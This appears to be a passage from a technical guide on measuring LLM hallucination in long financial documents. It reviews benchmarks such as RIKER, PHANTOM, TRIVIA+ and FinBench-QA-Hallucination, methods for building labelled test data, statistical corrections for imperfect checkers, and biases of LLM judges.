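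*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used RIKER to test 35 open-weight models at the end of 2025. The tests processed 172 billion tokens, with inputs of 32K, 128K and 200K tokens. The lowest fabrication rate at 32K was 1.19%, and every model tested at 200K exceeded 10%.

Those two results come from different models, so they don't show how much length matters. GLM 4.5, which had the 1.19% rate, wasn't tested at 200K, and only 11 of the 35 models were. The table shows six of those 11, with averages for all 11 calculated from the published rates. Each rate is the model's lowest across the settings tried.

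| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

All 11 models fabricated more at 200K than at 32K, although Qwen3 4B's rate rose by less than one percentage point. Most of the average increase came after 128K. Short tests also failed to predict how much worse each model would get. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B had the same rate at 32K, but at 200K one fabricated almost seven times as often as the other. Evaluators therefore need to test a model at the length people will use.

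A model can be good at finding facts in a document and still often invent them. At a context length of 32K tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.5%, a difference that a test with only answerable questions would not have shown.

Roig also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one. Many developers use zero for factual work, but Roig argues against this as a general rule, partly because a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of comparisons. However, each comparison included three higher temperatures (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). If temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time,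 so the result slightly favours zero.

The stronger argument against temperature zero is that models more often got stuck repeating themselves, producing answers that were neither correct nor fabricated. With 128K inputs, 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers ran on until they hit the output limit at temperature zero, compared with 2% at temperature 1.

RIKER's main weakness is its templated text, which lacks the irregular tables, restated figures and loose wording of a real annual report. Its error rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting errors in practice. Questions that require a total across all documents also get harder in the larger collections, because these contain more documents as well as more text. Roig, who developed the method, works for the AI company Kamiwaza, and no one had independently replicated the study when it appeared. The study tested only open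 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

### Near-perfect scores on HALC-Bench

Some newer closed models appear to have almost solved the problem. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) gives models 204 claims about companies' earnings calls, such as that DocuSign reported emissions of 8,700 tonnes. The correct answer is "not mentioned", because that company's call never mentions the measure, though other companies' calls in the same input often do. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%.

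The correct answer to all 204 questions is "not mentioned", so a program that always gave that answer would also score 100%. Because the test includes no claims that the calls support, we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 recognized missing information or was just quick to decline. GPT-5 mini's behaviour with Balzac's novels shows that the second explanation is a real possibility.

The benchmark also can't measure the effect of length, because it tested each model at only one length. GPT-5.5 received a million tokens and MiniMax M2.7 received 150,000, so even their ranking may reflect the difference in length as well as the difference between the models. Claude Fable 5 received its 850,000 tokens as a file and used search tools instead of reading them all, so its score is for a model combined with a search system.

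Dilmegani found no link between the position of the call and the error rate, but the scores imply that each position had only about 68 questions and that the questions differed between positions. Low scores on this test are more informative than high ones. GPT-5.4 mini scored 33.3%, so it treated two thirds of the missing measures as if the calls had discussed them.

### Numerical questions about whole filings

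Benchmarks with longer financial documents usually also have different questions. *DOCMATH-EVAL* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024) contains four sets of questions that require calculation.

| Set | Average words of text | Average tables | Average operations in the solution | Accuracy of human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, short | 507 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 91% |
| Simple, long | 2,334 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 87% |
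| Complex, short | 314 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 84% |
| Complex, long | 34,589 | 72.5 | 4.9 | 76% |

The best model on the complex, long set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 40.0%, far below the experts. Length alone doesn't explain the low score, because these questions also need about twice as many operations as the others. Zhao and colleagues also gave the models passages selected by a search rather than the full long documents, so some errors came from the search. Comparing the two simple sets is fairer, but they use different questions.

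For *FinQA* (2021), financial experts wrote 8,281 questions about short excerpts from company reports and recorded the steps of each calculation. *DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) keeps 7,437 of these questions the same but pairs them with the complete filings, which increases the average source from under 700 words to about 123,000.

GPT-3.5 answered 67.5% of the questions correctly when given the original excerpt, but at most 40.7% when given passages retrieved from the full filing. Failed searches probably explain most of this drop, since the best search method had the right passage among its top three results only 55% of the time. If GPT-3.5 had correctly answered 67.5% of the questions for which the right passage was found and none of the others, it would have scored 37%.

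This comparison measures the errors added by searching a long filing rather than by reading one. To measure the effect of reading, an evaluator could give a current model each excerpt alone, then with 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words of the filing around it. FinQA already includes the answers and calculation steps, so the evaluator could also tell whether a wrong answer came from taking the wrong figure or from a mistake in the arithmetic. However, FinQA has been public since 2021, and models may have seen its answers in training. Changing the figures in both the excerpt and the filing would guard against that.

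## Building labelled test data

To measure how reliable a checker is, an evaluator needs cases with known answers. The evaluator can have people label real model output, insert errors into correct text (error injection), or ask a model to write wrong answers.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Agreement on the labels | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People label real output | High, because reading a 100,000-token report once takes about five hours | High, until a new generator makes different errors | Lowest, because nobody knows where the errors are | Final test of a checker |
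| Inject errors into correct text | Low, once there is correct text | Depends on which errors the evaluator chooses | High, because the location is known | Measuring recall for each type and size of error |
| Ask a model for wrong answers | Lowest | Often poor | High only after someone has confirmed that each answer is wrong | Large training sets and early tests |

### Labelling real output

Labelling real output takes a lot of work, partly because errors are rare. If 5% of a generator's claims are wrong, people have to check 2,000 claims to collect 100 errors.

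For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a data set called TRIVIA+. Three models answered questions using reference texts, and 18 trained annotators labelled each sentence of the answers. To find more errors on the same budget, the researchers chose questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the known answer. In the finished set, 35% of the answers are unfaithful, but this isn't the models' error rate because it partly reflects how the researchers selected the questions.

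After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the second figure would have been at least 92%, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes. For the first third of the data, each sentence got two labels, two more if the annotators disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then dropped the least reliable annotators and collected three labels for each remaining item.

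Long documents make labelling harder. An annotator who finds the 12-cent dividend on page 3 of the Harrow Foods report will probably mark the claim as supported and never reach page 96, where the board withdraws it. If a claim has no support, the annotator has to decide when to stop looking. Annotators can also easily get used to passing claims, because most of them are correct.

Verdicts are easier to check if annotators are required to record their evidence. For each verdict, the annotator records the page and the sentence or table cell that supports it. For a "not found" verdict, they record the search terms and sections they tried. A second person can then check the evidence in a minute or two instead of rereading the report, and can spot verdicts based on the wrong column or year.

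If two people label the same text separately, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one annotator finds 40 errors, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The second annotator found 30 of the first one's 40 errors, or 75%. If the second annotator also found 75% of all the errors, there are 36 ÷ 0.75 = 48 in total. The two lists contain 46 different errors, so both annotators missed about two. The real number missed is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same difficult cases.

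Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is when errors are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* with the agreement expected by chance, *p<sub>e</sub>*:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If two annotators each flag five of 100 claims and have only two flags in common, they agree on 94% of the claims. But two people flagging 5% at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

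Experts are most useful for settling disagreements between annotators, many of which are about definitions, such as whether a restated figure counts as an error. They should also review a random sample of the cases on which the annotators agreed. In TRIVIA+, 11% of the labels that annotators agreed on were wrong, and a process that sends only disagreements to an expert would never correct them.

### Injecting errors into correct text

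Injecting errors avoids most of the search for them, because the evaluator knows what changed. It also allows controlled comparisons. For example, an evaluator can change the Harrow Foods revenue figure by 1%, 5% and 20% and see which changes a checker detects.

The results depend on which errors the evaluator injects. Altered digits are easy to produce but seem to be rare in real output. A more realistic edit replaces the 2024 revenue figure with the $380.2 million that the same table gives for 2023. To test for fabrication, the evaluator can replace the passage that answers a question with a similar one that doesn't. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of Korean financial conversations, has four types of error for questions that the source answers and one, fabrication, for questions that it doesn't.

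Someone still has to check each edit. Changing "8.8%" to "about 9%" does not create an error, and the supposedly correct text may already contain one. Edits can also leave traces, like the odd decimals in FinVerBench.

*LongNovel* combines injected errors with real ones. To collect the real errors, three models wrote summaries, two others scored them, and a sixth made the final decision. To create the injected errors, language models rewrote human summaries to include up to three of eight types of error. To get reference summaries of long Chinese texts cheaply, the researchers had people summarize units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, then joined consecutive units and their summaries into extracts of up to 100,000 tokens. An evaluator could prepare an annual report in the same way, section by section, although this would miss facts that depend on two sections.

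Two people checked 204 of the *LongNovel* test summaries, with an agreement of 0.902. They saw each faulty summary next to a faithful one, so they could look for errors where the two differed. People judging one summary at a time would probably agree less.

### Asking a model to write wrong answers

A model can quickly produce thousands of wrong answers, but the errors may be easy to spot. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared three data sets: HaluEval, in which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request, and RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, in which the errors occurred naturally. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set and also tested an LLM judge without training it. The table shows balanced accuracy, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

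| Data set | Origin of the errors | Trained small model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 99.6% | 82% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 81% | 83% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 74% | 77% |

The judge did about equally well on HaluEval and RAGTruth, so HaluEval isn't simply easier to check. The trained model was almost perfect on HaluEval but slightly worse than the judge on the others. The most likely explanation is that it learned what requested errors look like. A company that tested this model only on HaluEval would expect it to miss fewer than one error in 100, but it missed 23% to 30% of natural errors.

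### PHANTOM

*PHANTOM* was built for financial documents and combines several of these methods. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, describe a set of questions, answers and source passages that they expanded to different lengths. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, give more detail about how it was made:

1. Take chunks of about 500 tokens from four types of filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): annual reports, announcements of major events, summaries of investment funds, and the statements that companies send to shareholders before a vote.
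2. Have a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write a right and a wrong answer to a question about each chunk.
3. Have human experts validate a subset of these seed cases.
4. Surround each chunk with real text from filings to make contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

The experts therefore have to read only 500 tokens, although the finished case can be 60 times as long. Each question also appears at several case lengths with the same answers, which makes this a controlled test of the effect of length.

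The fourth step is the weak point because the added text can change the correct label. If a wrong answer mentions 1,900 shops and the added pages include that number, the answer is now supported.

Detection got worse as the contexts grew, and training a seven-billion-parameter model on PHANTOM-style data substantially improved its detection. TRIVIA+ shows a similar decline. On contexts under 1,000 characters, the LLM judge had an F1 of 71.2 and the trained model 72.5. On contexts over 5,000 characters, or roughly 1,250 tokens, these fell to 62.1 and 50.4. The questions in the two groups differ, and annotators may also have made more mistakes on the long contexts, so length may not explain the whole drop.

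PHANTOM's scores on the short seed chunks also need caution. Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a summary on an accounting software company's blog, reports a top F1 of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.882 for a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Llama also wrote the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

### What an audit of PHANTOM found

Chen, Zhu and Wang examined 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers from PHANTOM without running a checker. The wrong answers were more than twice as long as the right ones.

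| | Average words | Shortest | Lowest quarter, up to | Median | Lowest three quarters, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 76.5 | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 |
| Right answers | 35.0 | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 |

An answer's length often reveals its label. No wrong answer has fewer than 28 words, while at least half of the right ones do. A program that flags every answer of 28 words or more would find all the wrong answers and classify at least 75% of all answers correctly, without reading the question or the filing. Its F1 would be at least 0.80, which makes Qwen3's 0.882 less impressive, although the seed chunks may have a different mix of lengths.

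This also makes the trained model's result harder to interpret, since some of its improvement may have come from learning that long answers are wrong. The decline with context length is more trustworthy, because the same answers appear at every context length, so the clue from answer length doesn't change.

Copied wording also helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the median right answer, 54.5% of the three-word sequences also occur in the source, compared with 33.8% in the median wrong one. Checking whether an answer contains a digit helps very little, since 71.1% of wrong answers and 66.9% of right ones do.

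The set is also narrow. Ji, Seyler and colleagues report that 81.3% of its errors misrepresent the source, 17.9% can't be verified from it, and 0.8% contradict it. A checker could therefore miss every contradiction and lose less than one percentage point of recall.

To test other types of error, Chen, Zhu and Wang had a model write new wrong answers to 454 of the questions, once for each of nine types. They then checked whether each answer was wrong and gave the answers to an LLM-based detector. The table shows seven of the types.

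| Type of error requested | Attempts that produced an error | Errors the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same style as PHANTOM | 66.3% | 46.8% |
| Faulty reasoning | 88.1% | 38.2% |
| Unsupported inference | 100% | 26.4% |
| Wrong name or organization | 78.8% | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 97.1% | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 88.1% | 6.8% |
| Wrong or invented regulation | 99.6% | 5.3% |

A third of the attempts to imitate PHANTOM's errors produced answers with no error. Without the verification step, these answers would have been labelled as wrong, and a detector that correctly passed them would have been penalised.

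The miss rates apply to these new answers, not to PHANTOM's own pairs. The detector missed about one in 19 errors of one type and almost half of another, a difference that an overall score can hide. It also tended to miss answers that differed more from the correct one. Many of the number errors were small edits to an otherwise correct answer, while the PHANTOM-style errors were long additions.

Miss rates were about the same for short and long contexts (19% to 24%). This does not necessarily contradict the decline in PHANTOM, because this comparison groups different questions by length, whereas PHANTOM varies the length for the same question.

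The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%. Flagging every answer would have scored 89.4%, because 3,654 of the 4,085 answers with a usable verification contained an error. Chen, Zhu and Wang then improved the prompt, which raised accuracy to 95.6%. However, they describe the new detector as comparing each answer with the question, the source and the correct answer. Someone checking a new summary has no correct answer to compare it with, so the 95.6% can't be compared with results for checkers given only the source. They also designed the new prompt after studying the detector's mistakes on the same answers, and did not test it on new ones.

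### Seven desirable properties

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues list seven properties that a test set for hallucination checkers should have:

- errors that models made naturally
- test labels verified by people
- tasks with long contexts, which are useful in practice but hard to label
- separate training labels with realistic mistakes, for studying checkers trained on imperfect data
- statements that contradict the source as well as statements it doesn't support
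- answers from several models
- several subject areas.

They compared 23 existing data sets with this list, and none had all seven properties. Only five involved answers based on retrieved documents, and the contexts were short. The median length was about 1,200 characters in RAGTruth and 2,970 in Dolly. TRIVIA+ has a similar median, 2,800, but a mean of 9,300 and a maximum of 94,000, or roughly 23,000 tokens. Even its longest context is much shorter than a typical annual report. TRIVIA+ is the only data set with all seven properties, which isn't surprising because the same researchers built it and drew up the list. For financial text, an evaluator should add an eighth property, claims that require calculation.

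Human labels matter most when the checker is a language model, because a test set labelled by a model favours checkers that make the same mistakes as that model. An LLM judge's labels matched the human labels for TRIVIA+ only 74.9% of the time. With three examples in its prompt, the judge had an F1 of 92.9 against the LLM-written labels but 69.2 against the human labels.

### Test data that models have already seen

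Public filings are free and realistic test material, but models may have learned their contents in training. *The Stanford EDGAR Filings Dataset* makes this more likely because it provides 152 billion tokens of SEC filings prepared for training language models. Less than 0.1% of the dataset overlaps with Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages often used for training, so older models may have seen fewer of these filings than newer ones will.

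A checker that has memorized a company's real revenue can flag an altered figure without reading the source, which inflates its measured recall. To test for this, an evaluator can run the checker without the source. Any cases it still gets right for the correct reason, such as having memorized the real figure, should be put in a separate group or removed from the test.

Filings published after the model's training ended are safer, but only until a newer model is trained on them. *PhantomWiki* (Gong et al., 2025), which is unrelated to PHANTOM, instead generates new documents and questions for each test. As with other documents generated from known facts, the model cannot have memorised them, but they may be less realistic than filings. For annual reports, a sensible compromise is to use recent filings for the main test and keep some of the labelled cases private.

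### How to find giveaways

Before using a test set, an evaluator should check whether the labels can be guessed from the answers alone:

1. Remove the sources and questions, leaving only the answers and their labels.
2. Split the answers into a training half and a test half. Keep all answers based on the same source in the same half, because sets like PHANTOM repeat each answer at several lengths.
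3. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on the length of each answer, its words and punctuation, and the format of its numbers.
4. Measure its balanced accuracy on the test half. Guessing gives 50%, and with 400 test answers, half of them wrong, anything from about 45% to 55% is compatible with guessing.
5. If the classifier does better, look at which features it relies on and remove the difference. For PHANTOM, this would mean making right and wrong answers equally long. Then train a new classifier and repeat the test.

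When errors occur naturally, some clues really do predict them. A longer answer, for example, contains more claims and so has more chances to be wrong. Shortening it would make the data less realistic, so the evaluator should leave the answers alone and publish the classifier's score next to the checker's. If the checker scores 80% with the source and the classifier scores 75% without it, reading the source has added very little.

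## Testing the automatic checker

Published accuracy figures are measured on other people's documents, and checkers that do well on one kind of text often do badly on another. An evaluator who wants to check summaries of annual reports therefore has to test the checker on labelled examples of those summaries.

### A test on one's own documents

1. Draw a random sample of claims that the generator has written about the documents in question, and have people label them. Most will be correct, and these clean cases give the false positive rate.
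2. Add injected errors of each type that matters, because a random sample contains too few real ones.
3. Divide the documents into a development half and a test half, keeping all the claims about one document together.
4. Use the development half to choose the model, the prompt, the search settings and the threshold (the score below which the checker flags a claim).
5. Freeze these choices and run the checker once on the test half. Count the results separately for each type of error and each range of source lengths.

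If anyone changes the prompt after seeing the test results, the test half has become development data and the final figures need new cases.

Suppose a checker for Harrow Foods gives these results on the test half:

| | Short sources | Long sources |
|---|---|---|
| Altered digits caught | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Wrong years caught | 45 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Wrong calculations caught | 40 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
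| Correct claims flagged | 6 of 200 | 24 of 200 |

The checker's overall recall is 79%, but it misses more than half of the wrong calculations in summaries of long reports. A recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points when measured on 50 cases, and about 19 points when measured on ten, which is too wide to be much use.

Recall on injected errors probably overstates recall on real ones, as the results of Lovering and colleagues suggest. The evaluator should report the real errors from the random sample on a separate line, even if there are only a few. The evaluator should also repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, since some models flag every clean statement that their predecessors passed.

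### When errors are rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 18 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 correct claims, so 18 of its 116 flags are right, a precision of 15.5%. Reporting the share of flagged claims as the error rate would give 11.6% instead of 2%.

Better recall would barely raise precision, since a checker that caught all 20 errors would still have a precision of only 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise precision to about 65%. When errors are rare, the threshold should therefore keep false alarms low, even if that lowers recall somewhat.

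The checker is still useful for deciding which claims to review. Only two of the 884 claims it passes are wrong, so a person who reviews the 116 flagged claims will find 18 of the 20 errors while reading less than an eighth of all the claims.

If the recall *r* and the false positive rate *φ* are known, the evaluator can work back from the share of flagged claims *f* to the true error rate *π*. Flags come from wrong claims that the checker catches and correct claims that it flags by mistake:

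$$f=r\pi+\varphi(1-\pi)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi=\frac{f-\varphi}{r-\varphi}=\frac{0.116-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=2\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. They simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

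### When the correction fails

The correction fails if the checker's recall equals its false positive rate, because the flags then carry no information and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states this condition in its derivation. If the two rates are close, the result is unstable, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the inputs.

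Rare errors are hard to measure even with a fairly good checker, because the evaluator has only an estimate of its false positive rate. With 200 labelled clean claims, the estimate of a 10% rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. In the example, an estimate of 8% gives a corrected error rate of 4.4%, and an estimate of 12% gives −0.5%, which is impossible.

It may then be better to ignore the checker and have people label a random sample of claims. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected estimate is more precise than direct labelling with the same number of labels. For a checker with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, the condition holds only if between 17% and 83% of the claims are wrong. If 2% are wrong, the correction needs about seven times as many labels as direct labelling to reach the same precision. At that error rate, the checker would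 save work only if its false positive rate were below about 1.4%. None of the seven LLM judges that Lee and colleagues tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

The correction also assumes that the checker's recall and false positive rate are the same in the labelled sample and the new text, although the share of errors can differ. In the Harrow Foods test, the checker flagged 3% of correct claims about short sources and 12% of those about long ones. If the evaluator used the short-source rates to correct results for long reports, a true error rate of 2% would be estimated at about 12%. A new generator that makes more calculation errors and fewer digit errors would also make the correction inaccurate, because the checker's recall depends on the mix of error types.

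Comparisons between generators are especially error-prone because a checker can be less accurate on one generator's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points. The judge was far worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The difference between its recall and false positive rate was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

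Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each generator, and got better results with PPI++. This method starts from the human labels for one generator and refines the estimate using the judge's verdicts on unlabelled answers. It gives the verdicts less weight when they agree less with the labels, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but its estimate of about 15 points was three times the true gap.

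### FaithBench and FaithJudge

In 2024 most checkers were little better than guessing on hard summaries. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators label summaries by ten models for *FaithBench*, whose current version covers 75 passages. The dozen detectors they tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%.

These scores don't show how the detectors would do on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed. This lowered the scores of those five in particular, but the versions of MiniCheck, a detector not used in the selection, scored only 50% to 55%. The passages were also short, mostly 100 to 400 words. Even so, annotators working alone sometimes agreed no more than chance would predict, and reached good agreement only after discussing their differences.

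*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which does much better on the same summaries. An LLM judge gets the source, the summary to check, and other models' summaries of the same source in which people have marked the errors. On FaithBench, the judge was given nine labelled summaries and assessed the tenth.

When given examples, OpenAI's o3-mini judged summaries with a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without examples. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors (81%) and 27 of 203 clean ones (13%). The examples also raised balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1% on text written from structured data and from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering.

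The method depends on those labelled answers. Recall fell when the judge was given fewer of them, and a new document has none. Some of the gain may also come from repeated mistakes. If several models misread the same sentence, the judge only has to recognize an error that a person has already marked, which won't help when a new generator makes a different one. FaithJudge therefore suits comparing generators on a fixed set of annual reports, where people can label several summaries of each report in advance, but it can't check a summary of a newly published report.

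### SHAM-Bench

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven checkers on 6,461 texts from six data sets, in which people had marked the exact words that were unsupported. The texts cover six tasks, of which data-to-text is the most relevant to financial tables. Its 900 examples come from RAGTruth, for which models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote overviews of businesses from structured records on the review site Yelp. A typical error is to treat an empty field as a fact, for example by writing that a restaurant lacks a service its record doesn't mention.

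The table shows F1 by sentence on four of the tasks.

| Checker | Data-to-text | Questions about a passage | Summaries | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 mini with a prompt | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| MiniCheck | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| AlignScore | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
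| FAVA | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| PsiloQA | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AlignScore and MiniCheck did well on prose but much worse on structured records. Huang and Lane suggest that AlignScore flagged sentences that the records supported because it had not been trained on such records.

The two top-ranked checkers had been trained on RAGTruth examples. The Llama 2 model's F1 for marking the exact words that were wrong was 0.84 on RAGTruth's own summaries but only 0.32 on FaithBench's. It had learned from data with few errors, and it also flagged few in FaithBench, where errors were common. PsiloQA had the opposite problem, since 96% of its training examples contained errors. A team that trains a checker on its own annual reports should expect a similar drop when it uses the checker on court decisions.

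GPT-5 mini was the most consistent across tasks. Letting it reason before answering helped most on data-to-text, where its F1 for exact words rose from 0.32 to 0.53, with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.64.

Scores in different columns aren't directly comparable. Huang and Lane average F1 over the texts, and a text without errors appears to score 1 if the checker marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. A checker that never marked anything would therefore score well where most texts have no errors.

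Some of the human labels are probably wrong too. GPT-5 mini's flags overlapped with 75% of the passages humans had marked as errors. GPT-5.4 classified the passages GPT-5 mini missed and attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. If that's correct, GPT-5 mini found about 89% of the real errors. But no expert verified this classification, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same model family as GPT-5 mini.

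### FinBench-QA-Hallucination

The benchmark closest to annual reports is FinBench-QA-Hallucination, introduced in *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). It has 755 answers to questions about the 2024 filings of 57 large US companies. People judged 513 of the answers supported and 242 hallucinated. Kumar and colleagues ran six kinds of checker twice, once with the page of the filing alone and once with a few facts that a language model had extracted from it. An extracted fact might be that Procter & Gamble's guidance for 2024 was 4%. Nobody had corrected these facts, and some had the wrong period or value.

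| Checker | F1, page only | F1, with extracted facts | MCC, page only | MCC, with extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B as a judge | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Vectara's classifier | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Lynx, a model trained as a judge | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

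The high F1 scores mean little because they measure how well the checker identifies supported answers, which make up 68% of the set. A program that called every answer supported would score 0.81. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between verdicts and labels, is more informative because the same program would score 0. MCC fell by 59% for the Qwen3 judge when it received the extracted facts. It fell by only 9% for embedding comparison, but that was a weak checker to begin with.

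Kumar and colleagues found that the judges tended to follow a neatly formatted fact rather than the text of the filing when the two conflicted. If tables are turned into records before checking, a mistake in the conversion can therefore mislead the checker. The checker needs the original table as well, and code should confirm that each record matches its cell.

The page-only scores are probably somewhat too high, because Kumar and colleagues chose each checker's threshold on the same 755 answers they used to score it. The labels also have faults, since each answer had only one annotator and counted as hallucinated if its extracted fact was wrong, even if the page supported the answer. Qwen3 both wrote and judged the answers, but this seems to have made little difference, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B got almost the same MCC (0.49). The questions exclude calculation, so the benchmark doesn't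 show how well any of these checkers would handle a growth rate.

### Biases of LLM judges

Some biases matter mainly when a judge compares two texts. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four open models choose the better of two responses, then swapped the order and asked again. The judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. Stronger judges do this less often. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the share of reversals fell from 32% for a very small model to between 12% and 15% for the strongest ones, and sensitivity to harmless padding also fell. A checker that judges one claim at a time avoids the order effect.

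Other biases also affect single verdicts. Judges can change their verdicts when only the wording changes, and some are stricter than others. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness scores in 90% of the cases where judges disagreed most. It rejected answers, including some that matched the reference answer exactly, when the source did not explicitly state the causal link. Irrelevant details in the prompt can also influence judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that notes about a text's origin or date changed verdicts, usually without the judge mentioning them in its explanation. The prompt should therefore leave out the generator's name.

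A judge may also favour text by its own model family. To measure this, Awuni and colleagues compared how much support the same responses got from different judges. Each family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. Comparing one judge's scores for different families' responses would have been misleading, because one family may write better responses. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi not at all, although their actual biases were equal. Familiarity may explain much of the effect, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token.

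A yes-or-no judgement on a single criterion is closer to checking a claim. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used criteria that code can verify, and found that judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when the output was their own. If a judge misses 20% of another model's errors and 30% of its own, its recall is 80% for the other model and 70% for itself. If both models are wrong in 5% of their claims, their measured error rates would be 4% for the other model and 3.5% for the judge, before counting false alarms.

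Not every test finds this bias. *MÖVE* found no significant self-preference in any of its three judges after accounting for quality, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found family effects close to zero. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so there is no standard correction for it. It is safest to use a judge from a different family than the generator. Evaluators comparing several generators should measure the judge's recall on each one's output.

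### Panels of judges

When errors are rare, combining several judges can in theory raise precision. If three judges each have 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote has 97.2% recall and a 2.8% false positive rate. With 20 errors in 1,000 claims, precision would rise from 15.5% with one judge to 41% with the vote. If all three judges always make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

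In practice, judges share many of their mistakes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would give the same information is roughly:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

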